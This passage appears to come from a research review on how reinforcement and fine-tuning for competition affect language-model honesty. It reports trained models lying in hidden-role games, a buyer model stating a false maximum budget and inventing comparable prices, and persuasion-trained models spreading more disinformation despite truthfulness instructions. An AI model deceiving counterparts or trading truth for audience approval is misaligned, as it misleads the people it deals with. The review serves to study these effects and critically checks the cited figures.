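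The trained model's skill at deception depended on its opponent. When it played the hidden side, its win rate against Gemma rose from 52% to 74% during the first 180 updates, but its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played before, stayed at 37.5%. When it played the majority side, which has to find the liars, its win rate rose by about 16 points against both. Zhang and colleagues' trained villagers also did well against unfamiliar werewolves. In these studies, skill at finding liars carried over to new opponents better than skill at lying, though Zhang and colleagues did not report how trained werewolves did against unfamiliar opponents.

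Neither negotiation reward penalises lying, although negotiation does not require it. Liu and colleagues did not measure deception, but their trained buyer gave $30 as its maximum when its budget was $56, which Zhu and colleagues' judge would probably count as a lie. The untrained buyer disclosed its true maximum and paid that amount.

In Hua and colleagues' Craigslist setting, the untrained buyer revealed its private target price in 53% of its messages. After the buyer was trained to copy examples, this fell to 1%, and mentions of the market or comparable prices rose from 4% to 30%. Keeping a target secret is not a lie, but the buyer had no information about comparable prices and invented some of them, which the researchers call a limitation. The buyer learned this from the examples, and reinforcement learning then shifted it toward claims such as "final offer".

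### Competing for an audience

Training models to compete can also increase dishonesty when nobody has a secret role. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. The model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose the one they preferred.

The training used two methods, neither of them the kind of reinforcement learning used for reasoning models. The first, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to copy the message that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the losing message. GRPO would have given the two messages advantages of +1 and −1, making the losing message less likely as well. The second method also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought. Both methods used single messages, so there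 were no replies from customers who could catch a lie.

GPT-4o then compared the messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and news stories. These are the shares it flagged:

| Problem | Qwen: before | Copying | With audience's thoughts | Llama: before | Copying | With audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
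| Election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased for both models. Both had instructions to stay truthful. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% on the social media task. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The 14% increase in deceptive marketing is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches among 1,024 products.

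El and Zou describe a trade-off between competitive success and honesty, but dishonesty did not always rise with success. After copying, Qwen misrepresented products more often, yet its win rate against its untrained version was only 0.08 percentage points above an even split. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. The results show that audience approval can reward false claims, but they don't show that a model must make such claims to win.

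Developers could include honesty in the reward. In a negotiation, the software stores the buyer's real budget, so a judge model could penalise false claims about it. Results from He et al. suggest that such a penalty might just replace false statements with evasion, so the check would also have to count misleading omissions. None of these five studies trained a model with a penalty for deceiving its opponent.
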